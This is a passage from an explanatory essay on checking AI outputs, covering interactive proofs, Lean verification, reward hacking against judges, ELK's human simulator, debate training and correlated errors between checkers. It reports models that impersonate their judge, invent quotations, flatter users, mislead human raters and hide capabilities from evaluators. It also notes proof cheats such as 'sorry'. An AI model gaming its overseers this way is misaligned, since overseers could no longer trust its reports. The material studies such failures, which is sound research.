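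For example, let A have the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and B the rows (2, 0) and (1, 3). The correct product has the rows (4, 6) and (10, 12), but the AI gives the last number as 13.

| Random list t | A times (B times t) | C times t | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | Pass |
| (1, 0) | (4, 10) | (4, 10) | Pass |
| (0, 1) | (6, 12) | (6, 13) | Fail |
| (1, 1) | (10, 22) | (10, 23) | Fail |

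Half of the possible lists reveal the error, and at least half would reveal an error in any wrong product. If C has a wrong number in column k, changing the k-th entry of t from 0 to 1 changes the mismatch in that number's row, so the mismatch can't be zero for both values. Using ten random lists cuts the chance of missing an error to less than one in a thousand. By comparison, finding a single wrong number among a million by drawing them at random would take about three million draws.

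The AI must give its answer before it learns t. If it knew that t would be (1, 0), it could put any numbers in the second column of C without the check detecting an error there.

### When a person does the checking

The verifiers in these proofs never make a mistake. In *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, Zhang, Foster and Sedoc extend the theory to human reviewers, who do. Their review works like this:

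1. The AI makes a claim, which stays fixed from then on.
2. The reviewer chooses something to check, and the AI supplies the details.
3. If the check fails, the reviewer rejects the claim.
4. If it passes, the reviewer multiplies a running score, which starts at 1, by 1/p. Here p is the highest chance that a false claim would pass that check.
5. The reviewer accepts the claim once the score reaches 1/δ, where δ is the risk of accepting a false claim that the reviewer is willing to take. Running out of time before that counts as a rejection.

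With δ at 5%, the score must reach 20. Freivalds' check has a p of 1/2, so each pass doubles the score and five passes are enough.

The risk of accepting a false claim stays below δ whatever the AI does, even if it adapts every answer to the conversation so far. If the claim is false, each check multiplies the score by 1/p with a chance of at most p and otherwise sets it to zero, so the score doesn't grow on average. A score that starts at 1 and doesn't grow on average can reach 20 at most one time in 20. This holds only if p is a true upper limit at every stage. The reviewer can ask follow-up questions about anything that looks suspicious, but these count toward the score only if they have a known chance of exposing a false claim.

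Human mistakes raise p. If a correctly performed check passes a false claim with probability q, and the reviewer performs it correctly with probability c, then

p = 1 − c × (1 − q)

Mistakes can also make a reviewer reject a true claim. In theory, the chance that the reviewer accepts a true claim is guaranteed to be at least the chance that the AI answers every question adequately and the reviewer performs every check correctly. Suppose the AI always answers adequately. A reviewer who performs Freivalds' check correctly 99% of the time still needs five passes, and will accept a true claim at least 95% of the time. A reviewer who performs it correctly 90% of the time needs six passes, and the guaranteed minimum falls to 53%.

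Weaker checks make this much worse. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a conference schedule with 100 requirements, such as not having a speaker in two rooms at once. If the schedule breaks one requirement, a random draw picks that requirement one time in 100. An organiser who performs 90% of the checks correctly would need 332 passes in a row before accepting the schedule, and a good schedule would have almost no guaranteed chance of passing them all. If only a fifth of the questions were random draws and the rest followed the conversation, the organiser would need 1,663 passes. Checking all 100 requirements once would be far less work.

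Long reviews also tire people and leave less attention for each check. Zhang and colleagues illustrate the trade-off with a person checking the product of two matrices with 20 rows each. The reviewer may accept at most 5% of wrong products and reject at most 10% of right ones. They assume that a person who redoes the whole multiplication will make a mistake about 6% of the time, which misses the first target even though the method is exact. Five rounds of Freivalds' check meet both targets. Four rounds would accept too many wrong products, and six could reject too many right ones. But Zhang and colleagues made up the figures for human reliability, and if the full multiplication were easier than they assumed, it would meet both targets too.

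### AI models as verifiers

Zhang and colleagues also report simulations in which one AI model, the prover, defended an answer and another, the verifier, questioned it. They used 198 difficult science questions from the GPQA Diamond test and 513 harder ones from Humanity's Last Exam. The table shows how often the verifier accepted the prover's first answer unchanged, and the check's worth calculated from those rates.

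| Prover and verifier | Test | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Worth of the check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6, Haiku 4.5 | GPQA Diamond | 67% | 15% | 4.5 |
| GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4-mini | GPQA Diamond | 54% | 4% | 12 |
| Sonnet 4.6, Haiku 4.5 | Humanity's Last Exam | 25% | 32% | 0.8 |
| GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro | Humanity's Last Exam | 73% | 37% | 2.0 |

(A pair of Gemini models gave only eight wrong answers on GPQA Diamond, too few to judge the verifier.)

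Haiku's acceptance was useful evidence on the first test but not on the harder one, where it was at least as likely to accept wrong answers as right ones. *Trust but Verify* (2026), the source of these runs, attributes the failure to verifiers lacking the knowledge to judge the subject. An AI verifier can keep asking questions and still be unable to tell whether the replies are good.

In two further experiments on GPQA Diamond, Zhang and colleagues gave Sonnet the right answer and told it to defend a wrong one. Haiku accepted 6% of these defences, or 9% when they also told Sonnet that it was dealing with a smaller model and had to stay convincing. It accepted 15% of Sonnet's own mistakes. The difference fits Kenton and colleagues' finding that judges catch fewer of an AI's real mistakes than of the wrong answers experimenters assign to it, though the 15% is based on only 47 mistakes.

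The simulations don't test the theory itself. The verifiers asked whatever questions they liked, and none of their checks had a known chance of exposing a false claim. No people took part, so we still don't know how reliably a human reviewer would perform such checks.

### Proofs that a computer can check

In mathematics, a program can do the checking. Lean is a *proof assistant*, a system in which people or AIs write proofs in a formal language and a small program called the kernel checks them. Like the proof checker in the first section, the kernel can be completely predictable. It needs no secret coin flips because it checks every step instead of sampling a few.

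In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers written by AI, and mathematicians had to think hard about what checking a proof in Lean guarantees. *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (Xena, 2026) reports that about 45% of the papers came with Lean code. OpenAI has since retracted three papers, all without Lean code, because of a sign error. Xena argues that Lean code is strong evidence, but that readers should test AI-written code before relying on it. As of November, nobody had done this systematically for OpenAI's papers.

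One reason for testing is that a proof assistant establishes a statement only relative to the axioms and assumptions in the code, as Lee (2026) explains in *(auto)formalization, but why*. An AI could add the conclusion as an extra axiom, or use Lean's "sorry" command, which tells Lean to accept a step without proof. Both are easy to search for. A bug in the kernel is harder to spot, and Lean has had at least one that could have let a false proof through. If the kernel had such a bug, its predictability would be a weakness, because an AI could keep trying until it found the bug.

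The proof may also be valid but prove the wrong statement. Karazoupis (2026), in *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, deliberately built an example from Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. When Lean subtracts whole numbers, the result can't go below zero, so 6 − 20 is 0. Karazoupis used this subtraction where the conjecture needs an exact equality, so 3 and 3 counted as a solution for every even number from 6 up, including 20. Six separate kernel checks accepted the proof. Using several kernels protects against a bug in one of them, but all six were checking the same faulty statement. A person could have found the fault by trying the number 20.

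A short statement makes this kind of mistake easy to rule out. Fermat's Last Theorem says that no positive whole numbers satisfy a^n + b^n = c^n if n is at least 3. *What did the Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem formalize?* (Asher, 2026) examines the AI-written proof that Anthropic published. The proof's final statement is four lines long and uses only basic arithmetic, so a mathematician can compare it with the theorem in a minute. The code also proves the version of the theorem in Mathlib, Lean's shared library, so readers don't have to rely on the AI's wording. They can therefore be confident the theorem is true without reading the proof.

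They should be more careful about what else the proof establishes. Asher found that some of its intermediate results are narrower than those in the papers it cites, or use different definitions. He found no mathematical errors, but the fact that the theorem passed Lean's check doesn't mean that Lean has checked everything in those papers.

The same problem arises when an AI writes a proof in ordinary language and then translates it into Lean. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, studied OpenAI's proof that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can blow up. They found that the Lean proof does not correspond to the written one, so Lean's approval does not guarantee that the written argument is correct. They also proved that no computer program can resolve every ambiguity in mathematical prose, which means no program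 can guarantee a faithful translation.

Whoever reads the formal statement should therefore also read its definitions, and not rely on the AI's explanation of them. It would be safer still for a person to write the statement before the AI starts the proof.

### Examining the AI's student

In a difficult subject, the only available teacher may be the AI itself. Stuart Armstrong, a researcher on AI safety, points out that such a teacher could mislead people without saying anything false. For example, it could recommend a plan that would reduce cancer and leave out that it would do so by killing everyone. In *True understanding comes from passing exams*, Armstrong proposes to reward the AI for how well its student does in an exam that it can't foresee:

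1. Two AIs start with the same information. The designers use it to choose a huge number of yes-or-no questions, each about equally likely to have either answer.
2. The first AI receives new evidence and explains to a person what it has learned.
3. A random draw selects one question. The second AI, which has not seen the new evidence or met the person, puts the question into plain language.
4. The person answers, and both AIs get a reward if the answer is right.

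The first AI can't tell the person the answer, because it doesn't know which question will come up. Having the person memorise answers barely helps. If there are a million questions, someone who has memorised 1,000 answers and guesses the rest will be right 50.05% of the time. Always answering "no" doesn't work either, because the list includes the opposite of every question. The second AI can't hint at the answer, because it doesn't know the answer itself. The exam doesn't have to follow every conversation, because even a small chance of one gives the first AI a reason to teach well.

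One reader of the proposal objected that most of the questions might be about details that don't matter to people, so a student could do well and still not know the one fact that would change their mind. The same reader doubted that designers could often arrange for two AIs to start with the same information. Another reader suggested that the AI might teach a memory trick instead of the subject. Armstrong replied that the trick would have to work in a human mind, and that understanding is what helps people handle that much information.

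The examiners also need correct answers to mark against. In Armstrong's scheme, the first AI tries to convey its own updated picture of the world. If the examiners mark against that picture, a student who has faithfully learned the AI's mistakes will get full marks. The examiners could avoid this by asking about things people can later observe for themselves, such as the result of an experiment that nobody has run yet.

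## What happens when an AI is trained to satisfy a judge it can predict?

Armstrong's exam would reward an AI for its student's marks. Training usually works more directly, by pushing a model towards answers that a judge scores highly. Whether an answer is true affects the reward only through the judge's score, so if the judge makes mistakes, the model can also earn reward by learning what those mistakes are.

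### Two ways to earn the same reward

Suppose a model is right on a share p of questions, and the judge accepts a share a of its right answers and a share b of its wrong ones. If each acceptance earns one point, the average reward is

reward = p × a + (1 − p) × b

The reviewer from the first section passes 95% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones. If this reviewer judges a model that is right 70% of the time, training could raise the reward by making the model right more often or by making its wrong answers more convincing.

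| | Right answers | Wrong answers that pass | Reward | Wrong among accepted answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 70% | 20% | 0.725 | 8.3% |
| The model improves at the task | 80% | 20% | 0.80 | 5.0% |
| Its wrong answers become more convincing | 70% | 45% | 0.80 | 16.9% |

The reward alone doesn't distinguish the last two rows, and training uses only the reward. Which way the model changes depends on which is easier to learn. On questions it can't solve, the model can increase its reward only by giving more convincing wrong answers.

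A model can learn to exploit a judge's mistakes only if they are predictable. If a judge passed one wrong answer in five purely by chance, no style of writing would raise that share. But real judges have habits, such as favouring long or confident answers, and a model that has learned a habit on one question can exploit it on others. This is a form of reward hacking, which means gaining reward through errors in the scoring rather than by doing the task well.

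### Training on people's approval

Wen, Zhong and colleagues gave an early demonstration with human judges in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024). They used standard training on human feedback, with no instruction to deceive, and then gave people three to ten minutes to decide whether a model's answer was right. Training made the models better at convincing people but no better at the tasks. The rate at which people accepted incorrect answers rose by about 24 percentage points on questions about long stories and 18 points on programming problems. The trained models picked out or invented supporting evidence for wrong answers about the stories. Their faulty programs were harder to read and more likely to pass the simple tests people wrote. The models are old now and the judges were short of time, but commercial training has also relied on quick judgments from people.

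*Sycophancy* is a model's tendency to tell people what they want to hear. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, within days of its release because the updated model flattered users and endorsed their doubts and bad ideas. The company had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It later said that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

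OpenAI had tested the update before releasing it. A small group of users tried it and seemed to like it, but this was not an independent check, because the training had rewarded users' approval, among other things. Some expert testers had reported that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. The company had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update based on the other results.

### A reporter that repeats what people would believe

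People could recognise the flattery once they looked for it, but *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) considers an AI whose work people can't check by looking. The AI guards a diamond in a vault full of cameras and machinery. One part of it, the predictor, forecasts what the cameras will show if the AI follows a given plan. The AI then carries out the plan whose forecast people like best.

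Some plans produce a good picture by protecting the diamond, and others by putting a screen in front of the camera or replacing the diamond with a fake. The predictor must contain some information about the tampering to forecast the picture correctly when a plan involves it. The designers therefore add a *reporter*, a part that reads the predictor's internal calculations and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?"

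They can train the reporter only on cases where people know the answer. Two very different reporters would do equally well on these:

- A *direct translator* finds the predictor's information about the diamond and puts it into words.
- A *human simulator* works out what a person watching the video would believe, and gives that as its answer.

Whenever the video shows people the truth, both reporters give the same answer. They differ when the video misleads people, which is when the designers most need the reporter. So even a perfect training score doesn't show which one the designers have.

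Mistakes in the training data make this worse. Suppose people label 10,000 videos and get 100 wrong. A human simulator can match all 10,000 labels, while a translator that is always right matches only 9,900. Training would then favour the simulator for repeating people's errors.

Christiano and colleagues find it plausible that a reporter trained on easy cases would translate honestly in hard ones, since the predictor has already worked out most of what is happening. They don't claim that training would usually produce a simulator instead. But they want a method that works however the AI represents the world, so they reject any proposal for which they can describe one plausible case of failure. Their counterexamples therefore show that a method isn't guaranteed to work, but are little evidence of how often it would fail in practice.

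### Proposed answers and their counterexamples

Some of the proposals they consider improve the training data. Others penalise features that a human simulator seems likely to have.

| Proposal | Why it might help | How a bad reporter could still do well |
|---|---|---|
| A person runs the vault, tries to fool observers, and then labels the video | The operator knows about tricks that observers miss | It simulates a more careful observer, who checks for every trick a person could think of |
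| AI assistants teach people more before they label anything | People can label harder cases | It simulates the better-informed people, who may still lack some of the predictor's knowledge |
| People adopt whatever picture of the world gives the best forecasts | They gain the predictor's knowledge | That picture may contain nothing they recognise as a diamond, so they can't label the video |
| Penalise complicated reporters | Simulating a person is complicated | Translation may be even more complicated if the predictor represents the world very differently |
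| Penalise slow reporters | A translator can reuse the predictor's work | Simulating people may be quick enough on the training cases |
| Penalise answers that don't fit together across cases | A simulator may report tampering only where people could see it | It learns to give answers that pass every consistency check people can make |

Another proposal uses the order of the predictor's calculations. The predictor has to calculate what happens to the diamond before it can calculate what the camera will show. The designers could therefore penalise a reporter for using later calculations, hoping to rule out a reporter that depends on the predicted camera image.

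In the counterexample, a skilled robber first rigs the camera to show a safe diamond forever, and will steal the diamond only if nobody can find out. Once the camera is rigged, people are certain to believe the diamond is safe, but it is not yet certain whether the robber will take it. A reporter that answers as soon as it can determine either what people will believe or whether the diamond is safe will finish early and say that the diamond is safe.

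In early 2022, the research group behind the report offered prizes for better ideas. It received 197 proposals and awarded $274,000, according to the Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*. The winning proposals survived the counterexamples already published, but the organisers had a further counterexample for each main family of proposals.

The most popular family of proposals would reward the reporter if a second AI found its answers useful, for example in reconstructing the predictor's internal state. Honest answers about a hidden theft should be more useful than a description of what people would believe. But the reporter could hide information for the second AI in its choice of words. If the designers standardised the wording, the reporter could still hide information in its answers to questions that people can't check, such as what is happening on the far side of the moon.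 The second AI would then find the answers useful even though they misled people.

Another prize-winning idea starts from a series of robberies in which the screen goes up faster each time. Suppose the camera catches the first nine attempts but misses the tenth. The truth has hardly changed between the ninth and the tenth, but a human simulator would switch from "stolen" to "safe". The designers could penalise such jumps, but they would need to use changes in the predictor's internal state to measure how much the world had changed. That measure can mislead because a small internal change can represent a large change in the world. For example, if the predictor stores its information as sentences, adding the word "not" can reverse a sentence's meaning.

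### Aiming for the judge's final belief

Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, proposed training a model to predict the judge on purpose. The plan in *AI safety via market making* (2020) is for the model to predict what a person would believe after hearing every relevant argument, which may be much better than what they believe now. Training works like this:

1. A model, the *market maker*, predicts what a person will finally answer to a question.
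2. A second model, the *adversary*, writes an argument meant to move the person as far as possible from that prediction.
3. The market maker sees the argument and predicts again. The two repeat these steps a set number of times.
4. The person reads all the arguments and answers. The market maker learns from how close its predictions were.

After training, the designers discard the adversary and use the market maker to answer questions.

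Suppose the market maker predicts a 90% chance that an engineer will ultimately judge a bridge design safe. The adversary points out that the design ignores wind, and the prediction drops to 30%. With enough training, the market maker should start near 30%, because it can foresee the objection. Its prediction stays the same only when the adversary has no argument left that would change the engineer's mind.

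A belief that no argument can change may still be wrong. A person who can't follow the engineering might settle on the wrong answer, and the market maker would be right to predict that answer. Hubinger acknowledged that false arguments might be more convincing than true ones even after people had heard every reply. So the method makes the judge better informed, but the model still learns the judge's remaining errors.

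One reader raised a different objection, that the judge has to do more work in market making than in debate. Suppose the question is the sum of a long list of numbers, and the judge can add only two at a time. In a debate, the two sides can narrow their disagreement to half the list, then a quarter, until the judge has only one small sum to check. In market making, the judge has to reach the total from the arguments, which could mean going through the whole list. Hubinger replied that the judge could rely on the market maker's totals for the two halves, because the adversary could gain by exposing a wrong one.

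The reader answered that this works only when each question breaks down into simpler ones. Otherwise two errors can support each other. For example, the adversary could defend "8 − 5 = 2" by citing the market maker's answer that 2 + 5 = 8, and defend "2 + 5 = 8" by citing its answer that 8 − 5 = 2. A judge who can check only whether the two statements agree would find nothing wrong.

Gho, Muppavarapu and colleagues (2025), in *From Competition to Coordination*, tried a simplified version with 16 language models. Each model played both roles, and the process stopped after ten rounds or once three successive estimates were within 0.2 of each other. Accuracy rose by an average of 6 to 10 points among the Qwen models, depending on the set of questions. Among the GPT and Llama models, the average change ranged from a loss of 1 point to a gain of 5. But the models were given instructions but not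 trained, and no person took part. The market maker also gave its own opinion instead of predicting someone else's, so the central idea remains untested.

### A stronger model against a fixed judge

The human simulator is a thought experiment, but researchers can observe a real model learning to satisfy a judge if they know the right answers and keep them secret. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind did this in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026). (RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback.) They trained a model similar to Gemini 2.5 Flash on competition mathematics, with the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as its judge. The judge could solve about two-thirds of the problems itself. The model's accuracy began slightly below the judge's and soon passed it.

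The judge did not change during training. It read each solution eight times, and the reward was the share of those times it accepted the answer. The researchers used the known answers only for measurement, except in one comparison run that trained on them directly.

With the judge alone, reward kept rising, while accuracy peaked and then fell. The model had learned to insert comments that appeared to come from the judge. These were in about 90% of its solutions by the time training was 30% complete, and in nearly all by 60%. It also used authoritative language, skipped steps and declared some problems flawed. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

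Kenton and colleagues tracked the judge with the Matthews correlation coefficient:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) ÷ √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)]

Here TP and FN are the numbers of right answers that the judge accepts and rejects, and FP and TN are the same for wrong answers. The result is 1 if every verdict is correct and 0 if the verdicts carry no information. In the example at the start of this section, it begins at 0.77 and falls only to 0.75 if the model improves at the task, but to 0.57 if its wrong answers become more convincing. It can therefore distinguish two cases that produce the same reward. In the experiment, it fell steadily when the model faced the judge alone.

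The researchers then added a critic, which read each solution and argued against it before the judge decided. One model learned to be both solver and critic. If the solver's reward was 0.75, the critic's was 0.25.

| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy on new problems | After the peak |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% | Fell |
| Judge and critic | 74.7% | Held steady |
| Known answers | 77.3% | Held steady |

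The critic closed about 45% of the gap between training on the judge's verdicts and training on the known answers, a gain of only two points. This result comes from four training runs with a critic and three without. The researchers calculated a 99.9% probability that the critic raised peak performance, but they acknowledge that this figure is overconfident because it treats repeated attempts at the same problem as independent.

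Debate took longer to reach peak accuracy, but with a critic the judge's verdicts remained informative for much longer, and the solver stopped impersonating the judge. The steadier accuracy matters more than the slower start, because a developer without known answers to check against can't see when accuracy peaks or know when to stop training, since the reward keeps rising.

Adding a rebuttal from the solver made no difference with the normal judge, but it helped when the researchers weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its verdicts to under fifty words. Without a critic, the solver exploited the weaker judge sooner than the normal one. With a critic and a rebuttal, accuracy came close to what the normal judge had achieved with a critic alone. Simpler remedies failed, including having the judge choose the better of two solutions. The solver learned to exploit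 that judge even faster, because the judge's preferences depended on more than correctness.

The results also suggest that a judge's weaknesses can be easier to learn than the task. A model trained on known answers scored much higher on its training problems than on new ones. The gap in reward was smaller for models trained on the judge's verdicts. Kenton and colleagues tentatively suggest that this is because the judge makes the same errors on many problems, while mathematical skill is more specific to each problem. If so, the human simulator may often be the easier reporter to learn.

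### When the critic exploits the judge

The critic had the same incentive as the solver to exploit the judge's weaknesses. In early experiments its critiques kept getting longer, and it won on nearly every problem because the judge favoured lengthy arguments. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, a shorter account of the same work by Brown-Cohen and Kenton, reports that accuracy collapsed as a result. The researchers therefore limited critiques to 50, 100 or 150 words, depending on the run, and reduced the critic's reward if it exceeded the limit.

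Even then the critic used bold type and capital letters, and insisted that the judge had to reject the solution. Against the weakened judge, it often invented quotations from the solver. Kenton and colleagues believe that without a restriction like this, exploiting the judge is the default outcome of training with debate. However, the 150-word limit may be too short to explain a subtle error.

Instructions made little difference once they conflicted with the reward. The standard instructions told the critic to confirm correct solutions and never mislead the judge, but by the end of training it rarely conceded anything. Similarly, when the researchers told the solver to give wrong answers, it did so at first but then learned to ignore the instruction and reached about the same peak accuracy as before.

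Brown-Cohen and Kenton argue that a dishonest critic is acceptable, because developers keep only the solver's first answer and discard the rest of the debate. They compare the critic to a defence lawyer who argues as hard as possible whatever the facts. But a judge who often falls for false objections will also reward the solver for answers that avoid those objections, and such answers may not be correct.

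The judge was part of the difficulty. In a separate test, the researchers rewarded the critic for correctly classifying solutions as right or wrong, and it learned to do this reasonably well. When they rewarded it for persuading the judge of the correct verdict, it improved only slowly. The judge may have been too inconsistent to learn from, or its verdicts may have been too hard to change.

Wells and colleagues ran a similar experiment in 2026 with a less encouraging result. They trained a Qwen model on competition mathematics with a small Llama model as the judge. The solver's accuracy rose throughout, but the judge got worse. The critic learned to attack every solution harshly, so the judge rejected more and more correct ones. In the longer version of the debate, the critic first agreed with the solution and then attacked it in its final turn, when the solver could no longer reply.

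Accuracy can rise under such a judge because this kind of training compares several attempts at the same problem. Suppose the judge accepts only 20% of right solutions and 5% of wrong ones. Its verdict on any one solution is now unreliable, but right solutions still receive four times as much reward on average, so the model continues to learn from the judge.

Kenton and colleagues suggest that the two experiments' results differ because the Qwen model could already solve most of its problems at the start, so Wells's team handicapped it by limiting how long it could reason. Wells's team blamed the rewards, which always favoured rejection, and the fact that the critic spoke last. Both were also true of the main Google DeepMind experiment, so they can't fully explain the difference. The limit on reasoning and the stronger judge are more likely explanations. When Wells's team used a stronger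 judge, it deteriorated more slowly. Wells's team published results from one run of each version, so some of the difference may also be chance.

It is also unclear how much the critic needs training. In a 2026 study cited by Kenton and colleagues, Gould and colleagues found that a critic helped but that optimising it added little. They selected the best of many outputs instead of training a model. But in the Google DeepMind experiments, an untrained critic did no better than no critic. Both teams worked mainly on tasks with answers that a program can check. Nobody has yet shown that debate protects a judge's verdicts on essays or research plans, where the judge may find it harder to tell a sound argument from a persuasive one.

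### What an evaluator can't see

Mahran's theorem, introduced in the first section, is about overseers who can tell only some cases apart. It represents an overseer as a *partition*, which divides everything the overseer might see into groups of cases that look identical to it.

In Mahran's small example, each item is a worked solution with a final answer from 0 to 9 and reasoning that is either valid or flawed, which makes 20 possible items. The judge reads only the final answer, so it sorts the items into ten groups of two. The judge tests an AI by sending it an item and asking for one that looks the same.

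Suppose an AI reads both the reasoning and the answer but tries to hide that it can recognise flawed reasoning. The judge sends it a solution with flawed reasoning and the answer 7. The AI notices the flaw, but predicts that the judge will see only the 7, and returns a solution with valid reasoning and the same answer. The judge sees a 7 both times and passes it. If the AI does this for every item, its replies are the same as those of an AI that never reads the reasoning.

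| What the AI can tell apart | Result |
|---|---|
| Reasoning and final answer | Passes on all 20 items |
| Final answer only | Passes on all 20, with identical replies |
| Final answer only, but it mistakes an 8 for a 3 | Fails on some items |
| Reasoning and final answer, but it mistakes an 8 for a 3 | Fails on some items |

An AI that mistakes an 8 for a 3 must give the same reply to both, so the judge can see that one reply is wrong. The judge can therefore detect when an AI fails to make a distinction, but not when it makes an extra one and hides it. A judge that treated every failure as a sign of concealment would accuse the two AIs with a real weakness and clear the one that was hiding something.

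Adding a second judge who reads the reasoning improves the test. To pass, an AI must now show that it can recognise a flaw. But if it keeps replying with valid reasoning, it fails in the same way as an AI that can't read the reasoning, and the judges still can't tell the two apart.

The proof assumes that every distinction is exact, that the AI always gives the same reply to the same input, and that it remembers nothing between questions. In practice, perception is a matter of degree, and models often choose their words partly at random. An AI that can't tell two items apart might therefore pass the test on both by luck, with a chance of at most one in four. If the judge sends each item five times, the chance falls below one in a thousand.

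The AI must also know how its evaluator sees things. Training on a judge's verdicts is one way to learn this. The solver that impersonated its judge had learned part of it, though it was exploiting the judge's errors rather than matching the judge's view exactly. The theory also covers only the ability to tell things apart, not competence. An AI that copies every item back word for word would pass the judge's test without understanding any mathematics.

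Mahran connects this to the human simulator. The two reporters look alike in training because the overseer can't perceive the difference between them, so asking more questions of the same kind won't help. A source of information that the AI doesn't control might help. If the AI controls one source and the overseer compares it with the others, the AI can hide only what all the others miss. In the diamond example, a scale that the AI can't influence, placed under the pedestal, would reveal an empty pedestal whatever the camera showed, but it wouldn't reveal a fake of the same weight.

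## Is a second AI an independent check on the first?

An overseer who wants information that the AI doesn't control often uses a second AI, which is cheap to run and can read as much as the first one writes. Even if the second AI comes from another company and never sees the first one's answer, the two can make the same mistake for reasons that existed before either received the question.

Two companies may train their models on the same web pages, errors included. A developer may train one model on text that another wrote, and the new model may pick up the older one's habits. Models in the same family usually share a design and much of their training data. Even models with nothing else in common may work from the same context. If both read an out-of-date price list, both will give the old price.

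### How often two checkers fail together

Let *a* be the share of items that one checker gets wrong, *b* the share that the other gets wrong, and *r* the correlation between their errors. Then

share that both get wrong = ab + r × √[a(1 − a) × b(1 − b)]

If the two checkers' errors were unrelated, both would be wrong on a share ab of the items. The rest of the formula is the excess over that share. It follows from the definition of correlation, which is this excess divided by the square root in the formula. If each checker is wrong 10% of the time and their errors are unrelated, they fail together on 1% of items. When r is 0.6, as Shi and colleagues found for two models from different companies, they fail together on 6.4%.

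Suppose an AI answers 1,000 two-choice questions and gets 100 wrong. A second, equally accurate AI answers the same questions without seeing the first AI's answers, then accepts each answer that matches its own. If the two AIs' errors are unrelated, the second accepts 10 of the 100 wrong answers, but if their errors are correlated with r at 0.6, it accepts 64. The worth of its acceptance falls from 9 to 1.5. That is slightly below the figure for the reviewer in the first section who defers on half of all answers, even though the second AI never defers.

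A given correlation matters more when errors are rarer. Two checkers that are each wrong on 1% of items would both be wrong on 0.01% of items if their errors were unrelated. With r at 0.6, both would be wrong on 0.6% of items, or 60 times as often.

Errors can also be correlated without a common origin, because some questions are harder than others. If a quarter of the questions are hard, and each checker gets 40% of those wrong and all the easy ones right, each is wrong on 10% of all questions. Even if their errors on the hard questions are unrelated, both will be wrong on 4% of all questions, which makes r about 0.33. Replacing one checker with a model from another company won't help if the same questions are hard for it.

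### Twenty-seven programs for one task

Software engineers began arguing about this question in the 1970s, when some of them proposed *N-version programming*. Separate teams write the same program from one specification, and a computer runs all the versions and uses the majority output. Estimates of its reliability assumed that people who work separately make unrelated mistakes. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested that assumption.

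Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. They were told not to discuss the work, and each version had to pass 200 tests. Knight and Leveson then ran every version on the same million random inputs and compared the outputs with those of a program they trusted. Six versions never failed, and the average version failed on about 700 inputs.

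Two or more versions failed together on 1,255 inputs. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) gives 127 as the number expected from unrelated failures. Eight versions failed together on two of the inputs. The shared faults that Knight and Leveson identified all occurred at both universities, so a common teacher can't explain them. One of these faults was in checking whether three points lie on a straight line. They do if the angle they form is either 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one student forgot one of the two cases.

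Algirdas Avizienis, a leading advocate of the method, and several former students objected that the programming had been casual and the testing inadequate. They said a rigorous process would have removed most of the faults. In their own experiment with six programs, the 82 faults removed before acceptance included only one identical pair.

In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that their programs had failed less often than the critics' programs wherever the critics had reported failure rates. They also argued that counting identical faults doesn't show whether programs fail together, because in their data different faults in unrelated parts of two programs sometimes made both fail on the same input. A NASA study of 20 other programs also rejected the hypothesis that programs fail independently. Nobody had yet run a controlled comparison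 to find out whether a stricter process would reduce the overlap in failures.

Voting still helped a good deal in the experiment. When three versions voted, the average failure rate fell from about 700 in a million to about 40. Given the versions' individual failure rates, it would have fallen to about 1 if their errors had been unrelated. An engineer who assumed independence would therefore have underestimated the failure rate by a factor of almost 40.

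An overseer may not need a majority. Knight and Leveson describe an Airbus system that compared two programs controlling the wing flaps and disconnected if they differed too much, and a Swedish railway system that turned the signals red if its two programs disagreed. These systems can respond safely to any disagreement, so the danger is that both programs make the same mistake. An AI judge can likewise send disagreements to a person, but this won't catch mistakes that both AIs make.

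In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI. They gave the original specification to five coding systems running a total of 23 models and asked for programs in three languages. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200 entry tests, and 27 of those then handled a million inputs without failing. Two or more of the other 21 programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with the roughly 115 expected if their errors had been unrelated. More than half of the pairs of faulty programs from different coding systems failed on exactly the same inputs.

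Most of the shared failures came from one geometric error. The specification required the programs to check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many programs calculated the circle through all three points, which can be much larger than the smallest circle that contains them. For example, a circle of radius 0.5 centred on (0.5, 0) contains the points (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0.5, 0.1), but the circle through all three has a radius of 1.3. If the permitted radius is 1, a program with this error wrongly reports that the points don't fit.

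Having the programs vote in groups of three cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131. But more than half of all the failures came from a single bad program, which the other two in its group could easily outvote. Voting did little to correct faults that programs shared. The worst groups still failed on 419 inputs, because at least two of their three programs were wrong on each one.

### Mistakes in common across companies

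Errors in a computer program show up when its output is compared with a reference, but most AI judges grade answers written in words. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often language models share mistakes by comparing the models' answers to thousands of multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards. They looked only at questions that both models in a pair got wrong, since two good models will agree on many right answers.

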